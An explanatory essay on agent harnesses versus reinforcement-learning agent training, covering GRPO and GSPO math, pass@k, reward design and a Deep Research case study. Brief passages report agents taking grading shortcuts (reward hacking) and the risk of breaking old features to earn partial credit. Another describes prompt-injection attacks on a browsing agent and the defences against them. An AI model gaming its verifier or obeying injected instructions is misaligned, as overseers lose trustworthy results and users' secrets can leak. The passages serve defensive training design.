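# Training AI agents end to end versus wrapping chat models

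## What a wrapped chat model is and what an agent-trained model is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by running commands, searching the web, editing files or clicking through a website. The model reads the result of each action and continues until it finishes or gives up. A language model can only produce output, so every agent also needs software that turns some of that output into actions. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold or wrapper. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) defines it as "the prompts, tools, memory mechanisms, and control logic" that connect a model to its surroundings.

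Developers build agents in two ways. They can take a chat model, a language model trained to answer people in conversation, and put a harness around it without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets). Or they can train the model itself on whole tasks. The model attempts a task with tools, a test checks whether it succeeded, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. This is agent training, and "end-to-end" means that the reward depends on the outcome of the whole run.

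Agents of all kinds have improved fast. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built from real freelance commissions, gives a rough measure of how fast. Each project has a client's brief, input files and the work that a paid professional delivered, and human judges decide whether the agent's version is at least as good. One brief asks for a 3D model of the client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus photorealistic renders in two colours of gold. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, gives a figure of 41.3%. We can't tell from those two numbers alone whether training or better harnesses produced the rise.

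### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one small job through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model responds with some reasoning, then a structured request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The model can then request the next action, such as an edit. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool. The harness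 treats that message as the end of the job and returns control to the user.

The model chooses each action and decides when to stop. The harness determines what the model sees, carries out the actions, enforces the limits and keeps the full record of each attempt, called a trajectory. The harness also manages memory. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, and a long job with hundreds of tool calls can overflow it. When the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. If compaction loses a detail, the model has to find it again or continue without it.

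Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) describes agents as "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". This loop runs the same way however the model was trained. A thin wrapper is a harness that only runs the loop and executes the tool calls, with no task-specific logic or trained parts of its own.

### From wrapper to trained agent

Real systems differ in how much of the control over a task sits in the program and how much in the model's weights.

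At one extreme, a programmer fixes the steps in advance, in what Anthropic calls a workflow. In one of its examples, a model writes an outline, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and the model then writes the document. A chat model can do the work at each step but never chooses the next step. This makes the system predictable but poorly suited to jobs whose steps nobody can list beforehand. Fixing a software bug is often such a job, because it may require changes to two files or twenty.

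AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, is an example of a wrapped chat model that chooses its own steps. The user typed in a role, an objective and up to five sub-goals. The program then called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly, and the model split the objective into sub-tasks, browsed the web and saved files. AutoGPT became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it did not work very well. It repeated sub-tasks it had already done, made up facts and built on its own mistakes, and every step added to the user's bill. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, attributed part of the problem to the limited context window. Better memory in the harness might have helped with that. But GPT-4 had also learned mainly to give people good answers, which prepared it poorly for a forty-step task, and it is unclear from AutoGPT's failures which weakness mattered more.

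A wrapper can also be built around a reasoning model, which is trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to the Interconnects newsletter essay *OpenAI's o3*, the first reasoning models were trained mostly to get mathematics and code right, while OpenAI's later model o3 was also trained to use tools to find and handle information. An early reasoning model inside a harness can therefore reason at more length at each step, but it has had little training in the loop of calling tools and responding to the results.

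With o3, OpenAI applied the practice to a general model that people can also simply chat with. When it announced o3 and the smaller o4-mini that April, OpenAI (2025) said it had used reinforcement learning to teach both models how to use tools and when to use them. Given a question about California's summer energy use, o3 can search for utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a chart and explain the result.

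The models furthest from wrapped chat models are those that a developer has trained for one kind of agent work. OpenAI's Operator (using a web browser), Deep Research (long online investigations) and Codex (software) all began with models of this kind.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real computer desktop, provides a published version of the scale. Its results page sorts entries into three classes. A "general model" has computer use as one ability among many, elicited by prompting. A "specialized model" is trained specifically to operate computers. An "agentic framework" arranges one or more models in a structured workflow, commonly with a GPT-family model as planner and another model to locate the right spot on the screen. The classes are useful, but they blur the distinction between wrapped chat models and agent-trained models, because a pure chat model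 and a model like o3 both count as general models, and a framework need not be a thin wrapper, since it can contain a specially trained part.

### Why clean comparisons are rare

The leading general models have had agent training since about 2025, so "wrapping Claude" no longer means wrapping a chat model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 as a model that can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, which are other agents that take on parts of the job. If a start-up builds a successful product on Claude, much of the relevant training could have happened at Anthropic, so the product's success may not show what a wrapper can do by itself. The obvious experiment would be to compare the best chat model in a good harness with the best agent-trained model, but nobody can run it at the frontier any more.

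The mixing also begins well before reinforcement learning. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe midtraining, a stage between the initial training on general text and the later training that produces an assistant or an agent. They list Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the models that go through this stage. Agent trajectories make up a tenth of the data in their own recipe, built at NVIDIA. The full collection holds over a million trajectories from more than ten harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code.

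That tenth accounted for most of the gain from midtraining. In an early test, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of a model the same way and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The version without midtraining solved 59.7%. Midtraining on ordinary code data alone raised that to 60.5%, and adding the trajectories raised it to 63.5%. Learning from recorded runs is imitation, so it falls outside the definition of agent training above. Still, a "base model" trained on a million agent runs is a poor substitute for one that hasn't been trained on any.

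Using a model with no such exposure creates a different problem, because it may need a little agent training before it can serve as the baseline in a before-and-after experiment. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian company Yandex, notes that base models are not adapted to working as agents. Yandex therefore fine-tuned every base model in its comparison on the same agent data before testing any of them.

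One way to avoid this problem is to start from a small, older chat model. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter model from 2024. The drawback is that such a model is far from the frontier, and reinforcement learning may have different effects on models that are hundreds of times more expensive.

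### What a fair comparison holds fixed

For a fair comparison, the wrapped chat model and the agent-trained model must have the same base model, tools and compute per attempt. If the base models differ, researchers may credit agent training for gains that came from better pretraining.

An agent's tools affect its performance more than one might expect. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that its model made mistakes with relative file paths once the agent had left the project's main folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. This change would have improved the agent's benchmark results without any training.

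*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to prompts, memory, the environment and the evaluator. It compares the problem to motorsport, where an engine test bench isolates the engine, while a lap time also reflects the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy. Someone choosing an agent to buy probably wants the equivalent of a lap time. But when each model runs in a harness tuned for it, a higher score cannot be credited to the model alone.

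Compute per attempt is easy to overlook. Rodionov changed one instruction in an agent based on Codex to encourage it to stop and report when it met difficulty. A script then resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 percentage points across four model settings. Token costs also rose, and Rodionov accepts that the experiments cannot determine whether the gains came from better use of information or from additional computation.

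The Remote Labor Index has the same problem on a larger scale. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5, but the test conditions had changed too. Each model now ran in its maker's own coding harness with screen control added, had up to 24 hours per project, and worked with a critic agent that sent weak work back for revision. The spending cap was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The harness and the budget presumably account for some of the rise. Anthropic later listed Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and Fable 5.2 at 41.3%. A gap that large between two releases of one model line is harder to explain by harness and budget, and it suggests that the model itself improved, though it doesn't show which part of its training was responsible.

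### Capability gain and reliability gain

If an agent-trained model wins a comparison that holds all three things fixed, it may have learned to do tasks it couldn't do before, or it may have become more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. Zhai and colleagues point out that either change could raise ordinary accuracy from 30% to 60%, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one occurred.

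Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Training can give a model a capability gain, meaning success on tasks that the untrained model does not solve however many attempts it gets, or a reliability gain, meaning a higher success rate on tasks already within reach. Both can raise pass@1 by the same amount. In a hypothetical test of ten tasks, model X always solves three and never solves the other seven before training, and always solves six afterwards. Model Y solves six tasks half the time and never solves the other four before training, and always solves those same six afterwards. Pass@1 rises from 30% to 60% for both. If the untrained models get ten attempts at each task, X stays at 30%, while Y reaches almost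 60%, because the chance of failing ten times in a row on a task it solves half the time is about one in a thousand. Training therefore gave X a capability gain and Y a reliability gain.

Researchers run n attempts at a task, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. Zhai and colleagues add a second budget, T, for the number of rounds of tool use within each attempt. Pass@k means little unless T is fixed. In their example, which asks for the nationality of a film's director, the agent must look up the director before it can look up the nationality, so an agent allowed only one search will not find the answer by searching, even with a thousand retries.

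No experiment can give a model "however many attempts" either. Zhai and colleagues stop at 64. A model that solves a task once in a hundred tries will fail all 64 attempts slightly more than half the time, and the task will then look like one it cannot do. Fewer attempts give even weaker evidence. Singhal and colleagues take higher pass@3 and pass@8 scores as a sign that midtraining "raises what the model can solve rather than only its reliability". That may be true, but raising a task's success rate from 10% to 30% lifts pass@3 from 27% to 66% without any new capability. As the number of attempts approaches infinity, nearly every task becomes solvable, because models choose their output partly at random and almost any sequence of actions has some tiny chance of occurring. A capability gain is therefore always relative to some number of attempts that a person could realistically run.

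Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise the good one. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can run fifty attempts and keep the one that passes. A client who ordered a ring design has no such test, and automating the judgement is hard. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. Some actions, like paying an invoice, allow no second attempt. Going from one success in fifty to forty-nine in fifty makes an agent usable for those actions, though by the definitions above it is only a gain in reliability.

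## How reinforcement learning trains a model on whole tasks

In agent training, the trainer (the program that adjusts the model's weights) compares several of the model's attempts at the same task and makes the model more likely to act as it did in the better ones. The model therefore learns mostly from its own behaviour, which partly determines whether the training can give it new abilities.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train both chat models and agents, but they reward different things. Training on human feedback often treats each response as an independent case, according to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A person, or a model trained on people's preferences, rates a single reply. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agent training as maximising the reward R(τ) for a whole trajectory τ, instead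 of the reward R(x, y) for one output y to an input x. Suppose a user reports a software bug. A rater may like a reply with a clear explanation and a plausible fix, even if the fix doesn't work. In agent training, the fix has to pass the tests to earn the reward, and the model becomes more likely to take dull actions, like opening a file or rerunning a test, if they tend to precede success.

### One training step

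A training task consists of a request, an environment to work in and a verifier. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a set of 1,700 coding tasks that the company Surge AI used to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model. In 1,000 of them, the model gets a real software project at a fixed version and a written request for a change. Hidden tests check the new behaviour. They fail on the original code and pass with the task author's solution. Further tests check that whatever worked before still works.

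The harness starts a group of G separate attempts at the task. Mehta and colleagues use G = 8. The attempts diverge because the model chooses its output partly at random. When an attempt ends, the verifier runs its tests on the final state of the environment and returns a reward R, which in the simplest scheme is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The trainer then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

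Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fail gets −0.58. If only one attempt passes, that attempt gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this way of scoring attempts, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need to train a second model.

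The step ends with the weight update. Mehta and colleagues collect 128 attempts at a time, eight at each of 16 tasks, and make two updates from them. Their whole run took 216 updates. The attempts take most of the time. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 920 seconds per attempt in *LEGO-RL*, a Huawei system for training coding agents, and the agent's own work took 91% of that time.

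### Why tool outputs do not count

A trajectory mixes text that the model wrote, such as reasoning and commands, with text that the tools returned, such as file contents and error messages. The update should change only how the model acts, so the trainer applies a mask that assigns 1 to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote and 0 to every token from a tool. Tool outputs stay in the context because the model's next action depends on them, but the trainer does not raise or lower their probability.

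Without the mask, a successful database query would also train the model to predict the rows that came back. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, uses masking so that the model learns how to inspect a database instead of memorising the contents of particular ones. *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds that training becomes unstable when the environment returns unexpected text. *Search-R1* (2025) compared training with and without the mask on a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, and the masked version trained more steadily and scored consistently higher.

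### The objective

Mehta and colleagues and Du and colleagues both use GSPO, a variant of GRPO that Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed at Alibaba. The trainer adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ min( sᵢ(θ) Aᵢ , clip(sᵢ(θ), 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) Aᵢ ) ]

where sᵢ(θ) = ( π_θ(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x) )^(1/|yᵢ|)

- x is the task, yᵢ is everything the model wrote in attempt i, and |yᵢ| is the length of yᵢ in tokens.
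- θ is the set of weights under adjustment. π_θ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that a model with those weights writes yᵢ, given the task and the tool outputs along the way. π_old is the same probability under the weights that produced the attempts.
- sᵢ(θ) is the ratio of those two probabilities, averaged per token (the exponent makes it a geometric mean). It starts at 1 and rises above 1 as the attempt becomes more likely.
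- Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage, and Σᵢ adds up the G attempts in the group.
- clip replaces sᵢ with the nearest limit when it falls outside the range from 1 − ε₁ to 1 + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are small constants.
- min takes the smaller of the two products, and E is the average over tasks and groups.

If an attempt beat its group's average, the trainer can increase J by making that attempt more likely, but only until sᵢ reaches 1 + ε₂. If an attempt did worse than average, the trainer can increase J by making it less likely, until sᵢ falls to 1 − ε₁. These limits stop one batch of attempts from moving the model too far. Zheng and colleagues set ε₁ to 0.0003 and ε₂ to 0.0004. Because sᵢ is a per-token figure, a ratio of 1.0004 over 10,000 tokens makes the attempt as a whole about 55 times as likely. Any exact sequence of 10,000 tokens is extremely improbable to begin with, so the model's behaviour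 changes far less than one might expect from a 55-fold increase.

The original GRPO computes and clips a separate ratio for every token. Zheng and colleagues argue that these ratios are too noisy and can make training collapse beyond recovery, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts ("experts") for each token. In one such model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same text. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) disputes part of this explanation. In its experiment on mathematics problems, GSPO learned about equally fast with and without the ratio as a weight, which suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole attempts. The choice between GRPO and GSPO matters little to the question of new abilities, because both formulas multiply everything by the advantage.

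### Groups that give no signal

When all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. If each attempt passes with probability q, the chance of this happening under a pass/fail reward is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

With eight attempts per group (G = 8), a task that the model passes 10% of the time gives no signal in 43% of groups. That share rises to 66% at a 5% pass rate and 92% at a 1% pass rate. A task that the model never passes gives no signal. Larger groups help, but every extra attempt takes time and computing power. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists REINFORCE and RLOO among the other common algorithms with the same limit.

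The formula is symmetrical, so tasks that are too easy are just as useless as tasks that are too hard. Du and colleagues found that 44.7% of groups gave no signal in the first pass through their data with OpenHands, an open-source coding harness. By the last pass the share had risen to 51.4%, because the model had improved and succeeded on all eight attempts in more groups.

Developers therefore have to match the tasks to the model. Du and colleagues screened their candidate tasks by having a model attempt each one four times. The model failed every attempt on 72.7% of the tasks and succeeded on every attempt on 13.4%. They then trained the same starting model on different pools of 951 tasks. Training on tasks that the screening model had solved one to three times clearly improved performance, while training on a random pool of unscreened tasks left it unchanged.

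### Partial credit

A reward that distinguishes between failures can extract a signal from a group in which nobody succeeds. Mehta and colleagues use the fraction of new checks that an attempt passes, with one condition: if any test of existing behaviour fails, the reward is zero. In symbols,

R = 1[all tests of existing behaviour pass] × (new checks passed / all new checks)

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new checks scores 0.25. An attempt that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 old tests scores 0.

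The table shows a hypothetical group of eight attempts at a task with 12 new checks. None of them fully succeeds.

| Attempts | New checks passed | Existing behaviour | Pass/fail reward | Pass/fail advantage | Partial-credit reward | Partial-credit advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | intact | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | +1.81 |
| 2 | 6 | intact | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.77 |
| 3 | 3 | intact | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
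| 1 | 0 | intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.29 |
| 1 | 12 | broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.29 |

Pass/fail scoring would yield no training signal from two hours of agent work. With partial credit, the trainer can reinforce the attempt that passed nine checks, even though the model has never completed the task. Such near misses are common. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of large software features, the median failed run of the untrained Kimi model passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature.

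Partial credit helps only if some attempts get something right, because even better scheduling cannot reinforce an answer that the model never produces. *LLMZero* (2026), which describes a system in which AI agents tune the training of other models, reports a score of 0% on nine chemistry subtasks for every training method. The four-billion-parameter model being trained could not write valid SMILES, a text notation for molecules.

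### How new abilities could arise

So far, the mechanics suggest that training mainly makes agents more reliable. The update strengthens behaviour that the model already produces sometimes, so rarer behaviour is strengthened less often. A case that agent training creates new abilities would need to include an explanation of where they come from.

Many small training updates can add up to what looks like a new capability. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so 64 attempts will usually all fail. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete the long task about 35% of the time. A test with 64 attempts would probably show this as a capability gain, even though the model could already perform every step.

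In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on coding tasks with ordinary GRPO and a pass/fail reward. On the hardest group of training tasks, its success rate rose from 0.2% to 6.4%. The model may have learned from its few successes on those tasks, or skills may have carried over from easier ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Zhai and colleagues found that training shifted their search agent towards strategies it already used, and that most of the improvement came from how it used the information it found. But the trained agent could also answer a few questions that the untrained model had failed 64 times.

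A curriculum, which orders tasks by difficulty, makes this build-up more likely. As the model improves, it starts to succeed occasionally on tasks it used to fail every time, and the trainer can then use them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a curriculum of mathematics problems, without tools. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts the model needed to solve each problem, showed it worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

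The worked solutions were a small supervised warm-up. The model first imitates good examples, and reinforcement learning takes over once it succeeds occasionally. Hou and colleagues tested a larger warm-up on coding and research tasks, using successful trajectories from a stronger model. Warm-up followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 1.5 to 8.5 points. They also built a more efficient method, SPLICE, in which the stronger model takes over a failed attempt for a short stretch and then hands it back. If the weaker model can now finish the task, it is trained to imitate that stretch. The model trained with SPLICE solved 18.9% of the training tasks that had failed at first, compared with 8.1% with GRPO alone.

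These results show that training as a whole can extend what a model can do, but they are weaker evidence for reinforcement learning in particular, because some of the new ability came from the teacher. A developer whose model is already the strongest available has no such teacher and would have to rely on human examples or the model's own attempts.

In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model without a teacher or any successful attempts. The model explained what had happened in each of its attempts, and they trained it on the explanations alone. On one coding task, the model failed all 64 attempts before training and succeeded 1.75% of the time afterward. This suggests that the training helped, but a model with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, so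 the model may have had some chance of solving the task before training.

### What breaks

The first difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which actions led to the result. An attempt can take many turns; in Du and colleagues' OpenHands run, the average grew from 47 to 83 during training. GRPO and GSPO give the whole attempt one advantage, so they reinforce every turn in a successful attempt, including the mistakes. This should even out over many groups, since useful actions turn up more often in successes, but it can take a while. Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label individual turns as correct or incorrect, then checked which had become more likely after ten updates. GRPO had raised the probability of 44% of the correct turns and 45% of the incorrect ones. Their explanation-based training did better, raising the probability of 32% of the correct turns and 21% of the incorrect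 ones.

Some methods assign credit more precisely by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same state. But they don't remove the exploration limit. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that these methods also have nothing to compare when every attempt fails.

Training over many turns can also become unstable. Wang and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters on simple games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Scores rose at first and then often collapsed. In one game the models began with varied reasoning but ended up repeating the same phrases, which the researchers called the "Echo Trap". In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the variation in rewards under PPO fell sharply at step 40, an early warning of the collapse in average reward at step 90. Training only on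 the half of the starting positions with the most varied results prevented that collapse. GRPO benefited less from this filtering.

These were very small models, and the same study's three-billion-parameter model improved on a shopping website without collapsing. Du and colleagues also saw no collapse in 126 training steps with a 35-billion-parameter model. But stable training doesn't always help. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026) started with a small web agent that had learned from examples and succeeded in 49.1% of test runs. No GRPO setting credibly improved on that rate, and changing the size of the updates could only make it worse.

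Many failures come from the environment rather than the algorithm. Du and colleagues once saw their validation score drop from 0.556 to 0.150 because a fault in task setup had stopped most attempts from reaching the verifier. In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after one turn because the software could not read the model's tool calls. Du and colleagues exclude such crashes, since counting them as failures would penalise the model for faults in the environment.

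Bad tasks are also a problem. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate command-line tasks and their tests, and kept only the tasks that OpenAI's o3 solved at least once in 16 attempts. About half the candidates failed this check. The filter removes impossible tasks, but it also removes valid tasks that are too hard for o3, which limits how hard the training can get.

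A verifier can also pass work that it should fail, and the update then reinforces that work as if it were correct. Du and colleagues found agents taking shortcuts that exposed grading information, so they hid the project's version history during attempts and restricted network access with a component that the agent could not modify. Partial credit adds another risk, because an agent could pass new checks by breaking old features. Mehta and colleagues' condition on existing behaviour prevents this, but only for behaviour that the tests cover. Developers who watch only the reward can miss such problems. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, mentions one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

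## The case that training gives abilities no wrapper can supply

In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that spends 5 to 30 minutes on the web to answer a user's question, then returns a report with citations. About three weeks later, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained why OpenAI had trained a model for this job instead of building a program around an existing one. They were speaking in a friendly interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, titled *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, and they had a product to promote. But they were describing their own work, and Tobin had also tried the other method.

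### The argument

Before returning to OpenAI, Tobin worked at a start-up that built agents as workflows. Each agent was a graph of steps and branches, with language models making the decisions at some nodes. Tobin found that this produced prototypes quickly, but the agents soon failed in real use.

A programmer who scripts an agent's steps can't foresee every branch it will need. One of the interviewers had asked Deep Research when the next version of a car would come out, and wanted the gossip separated from the facts about the manufacturer's past releases. In a task like this, the best second search depends on what the first one finds. If a forum post mentions a leaked letter to dealers, the agent should look for the letter, but a programmer is unlikely to have written a branch for that. Fulford doubted that any script could be "as flexible as what the model is able to learn through training".

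Tobin also blamed the models at the nodes, which had learned to do similar things but had not been trained to make those particular decisions. A chat model has had a lot of practice at answering questions but very little at deciding whether six failed searches call for different keywords or a different approach. Tobin's general rule was that "you get what you optimize for". Where developers can reward the result that users want, Tobin expected training for that result to work much better than combining models that were each optimised for something else.

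Both accepted limits to this. Fulford thought a graph made sense for a specific and predictable workflow. Tobin said hard rules belong in code, for example when the model must never touch a certain database. Training can make a model very unlikely to touch the database, but a permission check will stop it every time.

The point about unforeseen branches counts against fixed graphs, but not against every wrapper. In AutoGPT, GPT-4 chose every step itself and still got stuck in loops. So the case against thin wrappers has to rest on Tobin's other claim, that a model is bad at making decisions during a long task unless it has been trained to make them. Researchers can test that claim by comparing the same model's performance before and after training.

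### How OpenAI trained Deep Research

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the agent runs on an early version of o3 optimised for browsing. OpenAI created new browsing tasks for the training, including some with known correct answers and open-ended ones that came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A reasoning model graded each attempt against the answer or the rubric. For example, a market overview has no single right answer, but a grader can check whether it covers the main competitors and gives sources for its figures. Rubrics let developers reward work that no automatic test can check, though the quality of the reward then depends on how well the grader judges.

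OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) adds that the company trained the model on tasks that required a browser and Python, using the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI says the model learned to search, click, scroll and read files, to calculate and draw graphs in Python, to combine evidence from many websites, and to backtrack when a search led nowhere. Tobin, who joined the project late, thought the quality of the training data was one of the less obvious reasons for its success.

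OpenAI followed Tobin's advice about hard rules in at least one place. A web page can contain instructions meant to hijack an agent that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI trained the model to resist them. In tests with text, five kinds of attack worked between 1.5% and 4% of the time before the safety training, and none worked more than about 0.5% of the time after it. But the system also has a hard rule that prevents the agent from constructing arbitrary web addresses, so a hijacked agent cannot leak a user's secret key by writing it into a link.

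### BrowseComp

The most striking evidence for Fulford and Tobin's view probably comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI published in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4o, a chat model, answered only about 2% of them even with browsing, o1 answered about 10% without browsing, and Deep Research answered 51.5%.

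The choice of questions explains some of the gap. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), OpenAI kept questions that existing models, including ChatGPT with and without browsing, had failed. GPT-4o was therefore almost certain to score badly. But OpenAI also checked the questions against an early version of Deep Research, so this filter can't explain the whole gap.

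General models have since passed Deep Research on BrowseComp by a wide margin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists the open-weight model Kimi K3 at 91.2%, and mentions 93.3% for a set-up in which several copies of Claude Mythos 5 work together. Developers use different harnesses, so differences of a point or two mean little. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric model, notes this problem in its own BrowseComp results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, sell these as general models, not research specialists. That doesn't count against Fulford and Tobin, since the leading general models now get agent training too.

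A model can score well on BrowseComp without having mastered research. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 63.9% on BrowseComp but only 11.3% on *LoHoSearch* (2026), a harder benchmark of long searches. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents could find every relevant item in a collection, as a lawyer looking for precedents may need to. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.4% on F1, which penalises both missed and wrong items. Agents in the Codex harness rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even after reviewing less than half of the collection. One possible reason, based on Tobin's rule, is that a model gets little practice at finding every correct answer if developers mostly reward it for finding one.

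### What else was different about Deep Research

Besides its agent training, Deep Research had a stronger base model, a fuller set of tools and much more compute per question than GPT-4o with browsing.

Fulford said in the interview that the product's quality was "definitely a combination" and that much of its analytical ability came from o3. The system card supports this. OpenAI rated Deep Research a medium risk for autonomy largely because it did well on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Its special training had been about browsing, so most of that coding ability presumably came from o3.

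Tools also affect another of the launch results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, Deep Research scored 26.6%, about twice the 13.0% of o3-mini, the next best model in OpenAI's table. But only Deep Research could browse the web and run Python. Separating the effect of training from that of the tools would require a score for o3 with the same tools but before the browsing training, which the table doesn't include. The gap was much smaller on GAIA, a test of everyday research questions, where Deep Research scored 67.4% and the previous leader of the public ranking scored 63.6% without Deep Research's training.

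*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* reports that Deep Research scored from about 10% to 51.5% on BrowseComp, depending on how much compute it could use. At the low end, it did no better than o1 without a browser. But training may be part of why the extra compute helped, because a model that keeps repeating the same failed search gains little from a longer run.

### Research agents before and after training

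*SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the effect of the harness from the effect of training. The Salesforce team gave open reasoning models web search, a page reader and a Python tool. They tested each model in its standard conversation format, then in a new harness, and finally in that harness after reinforcement learning. FRAMES is a set of questions that require facts from several sources. Scores are percentages for a single attempt.

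| Model | Benchmark | Standard format | New harness | New harness and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | FRAMES | 58.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Humanity's Last Exam | 12.3 | 13.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | FRAMES | 52.5 | 58.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8 | 9.9 | 13.2 |

On FRAMES, the harness contributed more than the training, adding 10 points versus 4 for the larger model, but on Humanity's Last Exam the training contributed more. The models answered many of the exam's questions by reasoning alone and made few tool calls, which probably left the harness less to improve.

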